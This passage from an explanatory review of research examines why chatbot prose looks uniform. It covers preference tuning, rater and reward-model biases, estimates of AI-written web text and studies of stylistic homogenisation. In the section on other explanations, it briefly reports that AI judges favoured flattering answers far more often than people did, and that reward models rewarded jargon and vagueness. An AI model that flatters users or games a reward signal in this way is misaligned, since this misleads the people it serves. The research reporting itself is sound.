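If the four answers have nothing in common, the Vendi score falls from 3.6 to 1.6. The model loses D because raters find it slightly less familiar, even if no rater thinks A is better than D.

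To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer that was more predictable to a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with an estimated *α* of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, though GPT-4 rather than people supplied the ratings for one of these datasets.

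Answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, so part of the estimated bias may reflect good judgement.

The estimate of 0.57 also can't go straight into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* from the average per token. For a 200-token answer and a *β* of 0.1, the power is 1 + 0.57 ÷ (0.1 × 200), or about 1.03, instead of the 6.7 that comes from using 0.57 directly. The bias would still have an effect, because small differences per token add up over a long answer. But a power as high as the 6 in the table is plausible only for very short answers, such as a name or a title.

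If typicality bias were the main force in preference tuning, models should become more predictable at that stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. At each stage, they had the models write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each story's tokens were on average. The table shows the change at each stage relative to stories from the same family's base model.

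| Stage | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | −7.7% | not used |

The stories became more predictable during SFT but not during DPO. The DPO stories were still more familiar than the SFT stories to each family's own finished model, partly because that model either is the DPO model or descends from it. In these two families, DPO seems to have strengthened a house style without bringing the writing closer to typical text.

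Typicality bias also can't explain why chatbots overuse certain words. "Underscore" and "tapestry" are rare in human writing, so a preference for the familiar should make them even rarer. Raters or reward models would have to favour such words for some other reason.

### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The instruction-tuned version used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors did.

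They then prepared pairs of abstracts for people to compare:

1. They reduced 50 other abstracts to keywords and had the instruction-tuned model write 500 versions of each.
2. They discarded versions containing any of the 21 words from their earlier study, such as "delve", because participants might recognise these as signs of AI.
3. They scored the remaining versions by adding up the percentage increase for every word, so that a word like "underscore" counted for much more than a word like "of".
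4. They chose 30 pairs in which the two versions were about the same length but had very different scores.

Developers often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, 90 per cent of them in Africa. Participants chose between two versions of a text and picked the one with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time.

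This is the split in the synonym example above, so even a preference this small could have a large effect on a model. But the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, most of them for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. They consider this exclusion rate normal for online studies, but they also suspect that real raters, who are often rushed, use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed the participants who behaved most like real raters.

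The statistical evidence is also weak. The main test gave a *p*-value below 0.01, but it treated all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each remaining participant gave about 19 of them. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tested whether the share differed from zero rather than from 50 per cent, the relevant comparison. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, which is not significant.

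Participants also compared whole abstracts, which differed in many other ways, so one word can't account for the whole preference. If five words contributed equally, each would account for a fifth of the reward difference, and at *β* = 0.1 the model would use each favoured word about 55 per cent of the time instead of 72. Some overused words may have put people off. When the higher-scoring version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs.

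An earlier experiment by Juzek and Ward, with 201 participants in India, found no significant overall preference for or against the overused words. Together, the two experiments don't settle whether raters like these words, but they show that any preference is small and that detecting it reliably would take a much larger study.

### What reward models and voters favour

The evidence is stronger for layout and tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. In an answer on exercise, the jargon version replaced "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" with "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which also makes the prose more noun-heavy. The study then compared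 four reward models' scores with the majority view of three people, using 100 pairs for each feature.

The reward models' choices differed from people's in 39.4 per cent of pairs, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. Training an assistant with a reward model can therefore increase jargon and vagueness that the people in the study did not want.

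Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these tendencies in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the one with jargon was the chosen answer 54.4 per cent of the time. This suggests that the reward models had learned to treat a weak association as a general rule. For lists, the figure was 65.5 per cent, and here people, like the reward models, usually favoured the version with a list.

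Ordinary users also seem to like formatting. Compar:IA is a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of these votes on 116 models. They estimated how each feature of an answer was related to winning, controlling for which models wrote the answers. The table shows how the odds of winning change when the difference between the two answers on a feature increases by one standard deviation.

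| Feature | Formatting features only | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | +16.8% |

These effects are small. If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, a 19 per cent increase in the odds means that the one with more bold text wins 54 per cent of the time. The 52.4 to 47.6 split in Juzek and Ward's experiment equals an increase of about 10 per cent in the odds, which is smaller than the figures for bold text and vocabulary but larger than the others. Tuning on such votes would amplify these preferences in the same way.

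We can't tell from the votes whether bold text caused the wins, because better models may also use more of it. In an analysis of formatting alone, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was associated with a 30.1 per cent increase in the odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7.4 per cent when they voted after more than one. This may be because people rely less on appearance when they have read more, although users who continue a conversation may differ in other ways.

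The result for vocabulary doesn't rule out the idea that preferences make writing more uniform. The measure counts different words within one answer, and a model could learn to use the same wide vocabulary in every answer.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace one specific habit to its source in the training data. They gave five simple requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 resulting stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and the professions keeper, clockmaker and librarian. More than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse.

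Because the training data for Olmo 3 is public, Hamilton and Mimno could count how often these words appear in the data for each training stage. They also counted them in 2,700 recent novels. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Chatbot stories | Novels | Web fiction used in pretraining | Stories used in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
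| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The 11 words are more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but far too rare for simple imitation to explain the result. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (reported as 3.8 per cent) contained any of them. The share was 3.0 per cent in the SFT data, 8.0 per cent in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

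Amplification could close a gap of this size. If a model started out using one of the 11 words in 4 per cent of its stories, raters would need to prefer such stories only about 63 per cent of the time to raise the share to 88 per cent at *β* = 0.1. The real starting share is unknown, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure what the model wrote before preference tuning.

Their counts also cover only the chosen answers, but DPO responds to the difference between chosen and rejected answers. It would therefore encourage lighthouse stories only if these words appeared in a smaller share of the rejected stories than the 8.0 per cent found in the chosen ones. If the words were just as common in the rejected stories, the habit must have another origin.

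Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, leaving gentle tales about lighthouse keepers, but they leave this question for future work. The simple prompts may also have contributed, because much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about particular games and cartoons, and the prompt "write a story" mentions none of them.

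### Other explanations

Besides preference tuning, the way models work could favour certain wording. Boggia points out that a chatbot produces text from left to right and can't delete, so any tendency to correct itself ("not X but Y") stays visible. But base models produce text in the same way, and Reinhart and colleagues found that base models used most features at close to human rates.

Juzek and Ward also compared two versions of Llama 2 with the same architecture. Human abstracts and GPT-3.5's abstracts were about equally predictable for the base version, while GPT-3.5's were clearly more predictable for the chat version. This suggests that the style comes from post-training, but it doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. Boggia attributes the "not X but Y" habit mainly to RLHF, while acknowledging that this is an inference from studies of single words.

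Another explanation is the large amount of markdown in pretraining data, which Freeburg proposes as the origin of the em dash habit. This is compatible with the preference tuning explanation. In the formula above, the reference model's probabilities reflect what it learned from its training data, and the reward determines which of those tendencies grow. Freeburg found markdown in the output of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the tendency to format text exists before post-training. Reward models that score lists and bold text highly, and voters who prefer them, would then strengthen it.

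Imitation of other chatbots is a more serious rival explanation. Models in the summary experiment by Karouzos and colleagues copied their teacher's stock opening, and the stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study became more predictable during SFT. But imitation doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be less or more varied than the data they should match, and that SFT can bring them closer to it in both cases. The effect of SFT on variety therefore depends on the examples. Examples from a tuned assistant can pass on its habits, but the first assistants had no earlier chatbot to copy. Imitation can therefore explain how the style spreads more easily than how it began.

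A popular theory is that "delve" comes from the raters' dialects. Juzek and Ward cite a 2024 article in which Alex Hern suggested that the word is more common in Nigerian English and other varieties that raters speak. They looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found none in which the words were especially common.

This test is weak because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in PubMed abstracts in 2020. At that rate, a million words would probably contain it once or not at all, and a dialect that used it five times as often would still use it only about three times. The 2025 experiment can't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward suggest age as an alternative explanation. Raters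 tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so raters may be early adopters of a normal change in the language.

Finally, some of the preferences may come from AI judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models, used as judges, chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Preference data from such judges could teach an assistant to flatter users more than data from people would. This may partly explain the upbeat tone of chatbot prose, although none of these studies tested the link.

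However, training doesn't seem to make AI judges favor predictable writing much more. Nik Khah and Bahreini also used their models as judges, asking them to choose between pairs of stories by the other model family. When the models were asked which story was better, training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. Because the study used only ten prompts, it couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

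Training had a much larger effect when the models were asked which story was more creative. The base models nearly always chose a real story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained models did so reliably. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. Larger models may judge more accurately, but a developer who used one of these small models to select creative answers for preference data could reward nonsense.

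## How much text on the web is now written by AI?

Chatbot style can reach later models through the web only if people publish a lot of chatbot text there. Researchers mostly measure the amount with detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether AI wrote a text. The excess-vocabulary method behind the PubMed estimates is less suited to the web because it works best on a steady series of similar documents, and the mix of web pages keeps changing.

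Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 9 per cent of American newspaper articles to half of all new articles in English. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things.

### From flagged pages to a share of pages

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The correction has the same form as the one for excess vocabulary, with the detector's flags in place of a word. Sensitivity replaces the word's share in processed papers, and the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) replaces its share in unprocessed ones. The share *p* of pages that contain AI text is therefore:

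*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table shows the true share of AI pages when a detector flags 10 per cent of all pages.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| 98% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, the true share of AI-written pages is about 10 per cent at a specificity of 98 per cent, but under 7 per cent at a specificity of 95 per cent. In the second case, nearly half the flagged pages are false alarms. Small changes in specificity have a large effect because most pages are human-written, and any of them could be wrongly flagged.

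Both error rates depend on the kind of text. The detector company Pangram reports that its free model, Open Pangram, made almost no errors on about 4,000 texts similar to its training data. But in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on English web pages from before 2022. It flagged 4.5 per cent of them, although hardly any could have contained AI text. Researchers therefore need to measure error rates on web pages.

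### About a quarter of pages

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues published the largest study so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken from January 2019 to August 2026. They removed menus and other boilerplate, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). They sampled heavily linked sites more densely because these are rare, then weighted the results to match the make-up of each snapshot.

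They ran Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. Binoculars judges a text by how predictable it is to language models. To estimate specificity, they treated nearly all flags in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as false alarms. As a check, they ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 of these older pages. It flagged only two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

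They estimated sensitivity from collections of texts known to involve AI. They then used a statistical model to correct for false positives and false negatives, allowing specificity to vary with a page's language, length, domain and links.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

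| Kind of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |

A site's centrality here is its PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are. The most central sites include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Among the least central are the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central of the six tiers hold 70.5 per cent of pages and account for 78.8 per cent of the growth since December 2021. The differences by centrality and language barely change after controlling for the pages' other characteristics.

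The size of the language gap is uncertain, however. Open Pangram caught only 36.3 per cent of AI texts in a non-English test set, while the commercial detector caught 70.8 per cent. The estimate for pages without English ranges from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent, depending on how the model handles detector errors and changes over time.

The narrow interval around 23.6 per cent also understates the uncertainty in the overall figure. Researchers cannot assume that any snapshot of the web taken since 2022 is free of AI text, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or more false alarms, for example because people have started to write more like chatbots.

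Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of their model with this assumption gave estimates of 22.3 to 24.2 per cent. In a pilot on a smaller sample, they let specificity change gradually instead, and the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 per cent. The data could not show which assumption was right.

Binoculars does little to resolve this because it performed close to chance on the web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. The corrected shares for 2019 are implausibly high, at 0.8 to 4.9 per cent depending on the tier, so the 2026 figure may include a few percentage points of uncorrected error too.

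The evidence for a large rise in AI text is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Visokay and colleagues tested a model in which the share of AI text stayed constant and only the detectors' error rates changed, and it fitted the data far worse.

### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Bestvater and colleagues' Pew study, which tracked dashes and "not X but Y" on the web, also used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The closest equivalent in Visokay and colleagues' study is 32.8 per cent, for English-only pages, so the real gap is larger than the gap between the headline figures. However, the two studies rank domains in nearly the same order.

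| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The columns cover different languages, and Pew's .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669.

Correcting for detector errors explains little of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues report the flagged share without a correction, but the detector flagged only about 1 per cent of their pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a specificity of about 99 per cent. If sensitivity was 72 per cent, as Visokay and colleagues found in one test of fully AI-generated English text, correcting for both error rates raises the estimate from 10 per cent to 12.7 per cent. Weighting doesn't explain the gap either, because a simple random sample of pages already represents the snapshot. With 10,000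 pages, the margin of sampling error is about 0.6 points.

Leaving out short pages makes a much bigger difference. Only 58 per cent of pages in Common Crawl pass Visokay and colleagues' 500-character test. If the same is true of English pages, and no shorter pages contain AI text, then 32.8 per cent of the longer pages is about 19 per cent of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 per cent, but 10 is below it.

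Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two teams used the detector. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and researchers choose the cut-off:

- Bestvater and colleagues counted pages with a score of at least 0.2, which they chose to match the results of a commercial Pangram model. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), the zone for AI-edited text starts at 0.16, so Pew's cut-off may miss some light editing.
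- Visokay and colleagues set their cut-off for English so that the detector would flag 1 per cent of the human texts in a test collection.
- Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector all the text on a page, which can include menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. Boilerplate could hide signs of AI in the rest of the page.

Pages from before ChatGPT allow a rough comparison of the two procedures' false alarms. Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5 per cent of these pages, but their sample included many from central sites, where false alarms were more common. Weighting the tiers by their share of pages reduces the rate to about 3 per cent, and dividing by all pages, including short ones, reduces it further to about 2 per cent. That is still about twice Pew's rate. Visokay and colleagues' procedure therefore seems to flag more pages whether or not AI text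 is present, although their correction should remove most of the extra false alarms. Scoring the same pages with both procedures would show how much each difference matters.

Two detectors can give similar totals but disagree about individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial model, and it agreed with Open Pangram on 96 per cent of them. But most of the pages were clearly written by humans, which makes agreement easy. Their figures imply that when one model flagged a page as AI-written, the other did so only about 63 per cent of the time.

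### New articles and existing pages

A web snapshot contains many pages that predate chatbots. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35 per cent of the pages in the July 2026 sample that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release. A separate study found the same share among new pages in the Internet Archive. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a typical snapshot have a machine-readable date, and these may not be representative of new pages in general.

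The highest estimate is for articles alone. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 report by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if AI had written most of it, and averaged the results of three detectors. The AI-generated share reached 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years. It has stayed close to 50 per cent since early 2025.

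Correcting for the detectors' measured errors changes this figure by less than half a percentage point. The three detectors flagged 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and on average missed no more than 2 per cent of test articles by three recent models. But Graphite did not test the detectors on AI-written articles that people had edited.

An audit of American newspapers found a much lower share. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent of them, 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of AI and human writing. An independent test put its false alarm rate at 0.08 per cent, too low to change these figures much.

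Among newspapers, the share was 1.7 per cent at those with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. It was 8.0 per cent for articles in English and 31.0 per cent for articles in other languages, mostly Spanish. This is the reverse of the language gap on the web as a whole, possibly because American newspapers use AI to translate. To check whether translation itself caused false alarms, Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles. Translation usually lowered the detector's scores.

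The table brings the estimates together.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | Generated or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages of any kind | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
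| Graphite | New English articles | Mostly AI | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Wholly or partly AI | 9% |

Search Engine Journal attributes most of the difference between Pew's and Graphite's figures to their samples, since Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI. Timing also contributes, because Pew's 35 per cent covers everything since ChatGPT came out, including 2023, when AI articles were less common. If Graphite's share rose evenly between its published figures, and the number of articles stayed the same each month, its average since ChatGPT's release would be about 38 per cent, close to Pew's figure.

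The AI share of all pages can keep growing even if the AI share of new pages has levelled off, as Graphite found. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the web each year, and AI writes half of them. Starting from zero, the AI share of all pages would be 10 per cent after one year, 18 per cent after two and 24 per cent after three.

In this example, growth slows each year, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up after January 2025. This may be partly because AI's share of new articles was still rising for most of the earlier period. AI may also have spread to other kinds of pages, or the number of false alarms may have grown.

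The plateau could be partly due to AI text becoming harder to detect. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its detector, it acknowledged that the previous version had mistaken some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing. Graphite suspects instead that publishers have lost interest because AI articles do badly in search results.

### Words, readers and training data

The 24 per cent figure is a share of pages. Longer pages are more likely to contain AI text, so pages with AI text may hold a larger share of words. If Visokay and colleagues' short, medium and long pages averaged 100, 220 and 900 words (invented figures), pages with AI text would hold about 28 per cent of words. This may overstate the effect of length, because the model assumes that the detector is equally sensitive on pages of every length.

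But AI may have written only a small part of a flagged page. In one collection of essays and scientific texts, Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change the user's own text. Such edits can still add chatbot vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text.

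Readers probably see less AI text than its share of pages suggests. PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would land on each site, is a rough measure of attention. The most central sites have about 4 per cent of eligible pages but receive 30 per cent of attention by this measure. Weighting Visokay and colleagues' estimates by PageRank would reduce the AI share from 24 per cent to between 16 and 21 per cent.

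People who use search engines may see even less AI writing. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* describes a 2025 analysis in which Graphite classified 86 per cent of articles ranking in Google Search as human-written. None of these estimates covers what people read behind logins, in apps or on sites that block Common Crawl. Some of the sites that block it have paywalls and presumably publish mostly human-written articles, so Common Crawl may overstate the AI share of new articles.

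The share of AI text in training data could be higher or lower than its share of the web, depending on which pages pass the developers' filters and how old those pages are. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 11 per cent of eligible pages contained AI text in January 2025, just after the last snapshot used for Olmo 3. Many of the earlier snapshots would have contained much less. A developer who pools snapshots from many years therefore starts with a lower share of AI text than one who uses only the newest.

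## Are web pages and human speakers becoming more uniform?

More AI text does not necessarily make the web more uniform. In the sentence-length example at the start, adding five identical texts to five varied ones increased the measured variation. To test for uniformity, researchers have to compare texts with each other, and few have done so on a large scale. Many more have counted the words that chatbots overuse. These counts can show a shift in the average style but not a loss of variation.

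### Ideas, tone and style on new web pages

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new pages from the Internet Archive for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. The researchers aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from each site. From each page they kept the longest paragraph, if it was in English and had at least 100 words. The share of pages that a Pangram detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had reached about 35 per cent by mid-2025.

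The team then tested six common beliefs about AI text. They calculated a monthly measure for each belief and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. They also surveyed about 300 American adults on whether they agreed with each belief.

| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI text | *p*-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | +0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
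| False information is increasing | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | +0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Text is longer but contains less | How far a file shrinks when compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | +0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

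Only the results for ideas and tone were statistically significant. The AI pages had an average similarity in meaning of 0.070, 33 per cent higher than the 0.053 for the other pages. Their average score for positive tone was about twice as high (0.70 compared with 0.34).

The 33 per cent difference in similarity applies to pairs of AI pages, and the effect on the web as a whole is much smaller. When 35 per cent of pages contain AI text, only about 12 per cent of random pairs consist of two such pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than pairs of human pages, the average similarity across all pairs would be about 4 per cent higher than without AI.

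AI pages may also resemble each other because of their subjects. If businesses use AI mainly for product descriptions and advice articles, those pages would be similar and cheerful even if people wrote them. The monthly correlations can't rule this out, because AI text became more common over the period and would correlate with anything else that increased, even for unrelated reasons. The finding on false information is limited because the fact-checkers covered only about 250 websites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

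### Could the style test have found a change?

According to their methods section, Dolezal and colleagues measured style by comparing the three-character sequences in the first 2,000 characters of each text. For each pair of texts, they divided the number of different sequences found in both by the number found in either. For example, "planting" contains six sequences (pla, lan, ant, nti, tin, ing) and "planted" five (pla, lan, ant, nte, ted). The words share three of eight different sequences, so their overlap is 0.375. This method is simpler than the comparison of "writing style embeddings" that the researchers say they made.

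This measure would miss most of what makes the chatbot register distinctive. It records whether a sequence occurs but not how often, so "ing" counts the same in a text with one participial clause as in a text with ten. The overlap also depends on subject and length. For example, two texts about planting share sequences whatever their style.

The test can detect only narrowing, so even with a better measure it could miss a pure shift in register. With 33 monthly values, it also has little power to detect narrowing. The 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.24 is about −0.11 to 0.54, which includes the 0.47 found for meaning. The test therefore can't rule out the view, held by 83 per cent of adults, that individual styles are disappearing.

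### Variation in stories, local news and research abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured stylistic variation more directly. The University of Southern California team collected 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news network Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint archive arXiv. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month from January 2018. The data end in November 2023 for Patch and November 2024 for Reddit and arXiv.

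After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three collections. In the arXiv abstracts, it was already falling before the release and fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. In the Reddit stories, it had no clear trend before the release and declined afterwards. At Patch, it had been rising slightly, dropped immediately at the release, and then declined slowly (*p* = 0.049). Newsrooms could only have adopted ChatGPT gradually, so the immediate drop probably has some other cause, such as a change in what Patch published.

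Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI could predict later changes in variance. It could for arXiv and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the model uses lags of up to 20 months and estimates about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. The detector was Binoculars, which Visokay and colleagues found performed close to chance on web pages.

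The team's experiment gives stronger evidence that AI editing can narrow style. They took 1,000 texts each from Reddit and arXiv, all written before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B either rephrase them or correct their grammar and syntax. The meaning hardly changed. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source, the variance in complexity fell significantly, by 18 to about 50 per cent. But when Llama 3 corrected the arXiv abstracts, the variance rose by 23 per cent (*p* = 0.066), so the effect of light editing can depend on the model.

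Editing also made authors' traits harder to predict from their writing. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on other collections of original texts to predict traits such as age group, gender and political party. On the edited versions, the classifiers' accuracy scores fell by 5 to 9 points out of 100, and they more often classified the author as older, male or a Democrat. Some of the drop may have occurred because the classifiers' training data did not include this kind of text.

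### Petitions with and without an AI tool

Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so it is hard to rule out other causes for a fall in variation after its release. The petition site Change.org, however, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to its own AI writing tool on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. The tool drafts a petition from a short description.

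Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this gap for a difference-in-differences analysis in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They measured how petitions changed in the three countries with the tool and subtracted the change in Australia over the same period. In an invented example, if similarity between petitions rose by 0.06 with the tool and by 0.01 in Australia, the estimated effect would be 0.05. The method assumes that all four countries would have followed the same trend without the tool, and their trends were parallel before it arrived.

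| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 (23%) |
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades (19%) |
| Variety of words within a petition | 0.80 | +0.049 (6%) |

The average petition used a more varied vocabulary, but petitions as a group became more alike. Titles had mostly used short verbs such as "stop", and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common. Raters thought petitions from people with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to reach ten signatures or receive a comment.

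The estimates are averages for everyone with access to the tool. Corpus and colleagues estimate that just over half of the petitions from this group were AI-generated, so the effect on petitions that used the tool is probably larger. The similarity measure covers meaning as well as style, so it can't show how much of the 23 per cent is stylistic. The tool also used one model with one fixed set of instructions, which probably makes texts more alike than a free choice of chatbots would.

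### Student reports and news in 34 languages

Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, studied reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University where the task has stayed the same since 2021. Every semester, students write a report on one of the same four datasets. The team compared 1,619 of these reports with academic text by four chatbots and with 278 articles by professional statisticians from before ChatGPT.

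The students' grammar and choice of verbs became more like those of the chatbots, especially in the first and last fifths of the reports, roughly the introductions and conclusions. These parts have the least statistical output to describe, so they are perhaps the easiest to hand over to a chatbot. The students' style also became more like that of the professionals. The chatbot texts were continuations of academic papers, so any move towards academic prose would bring the students closer to both groups. The comparison concerns average style and doesn't show whether the reports became more like one another.

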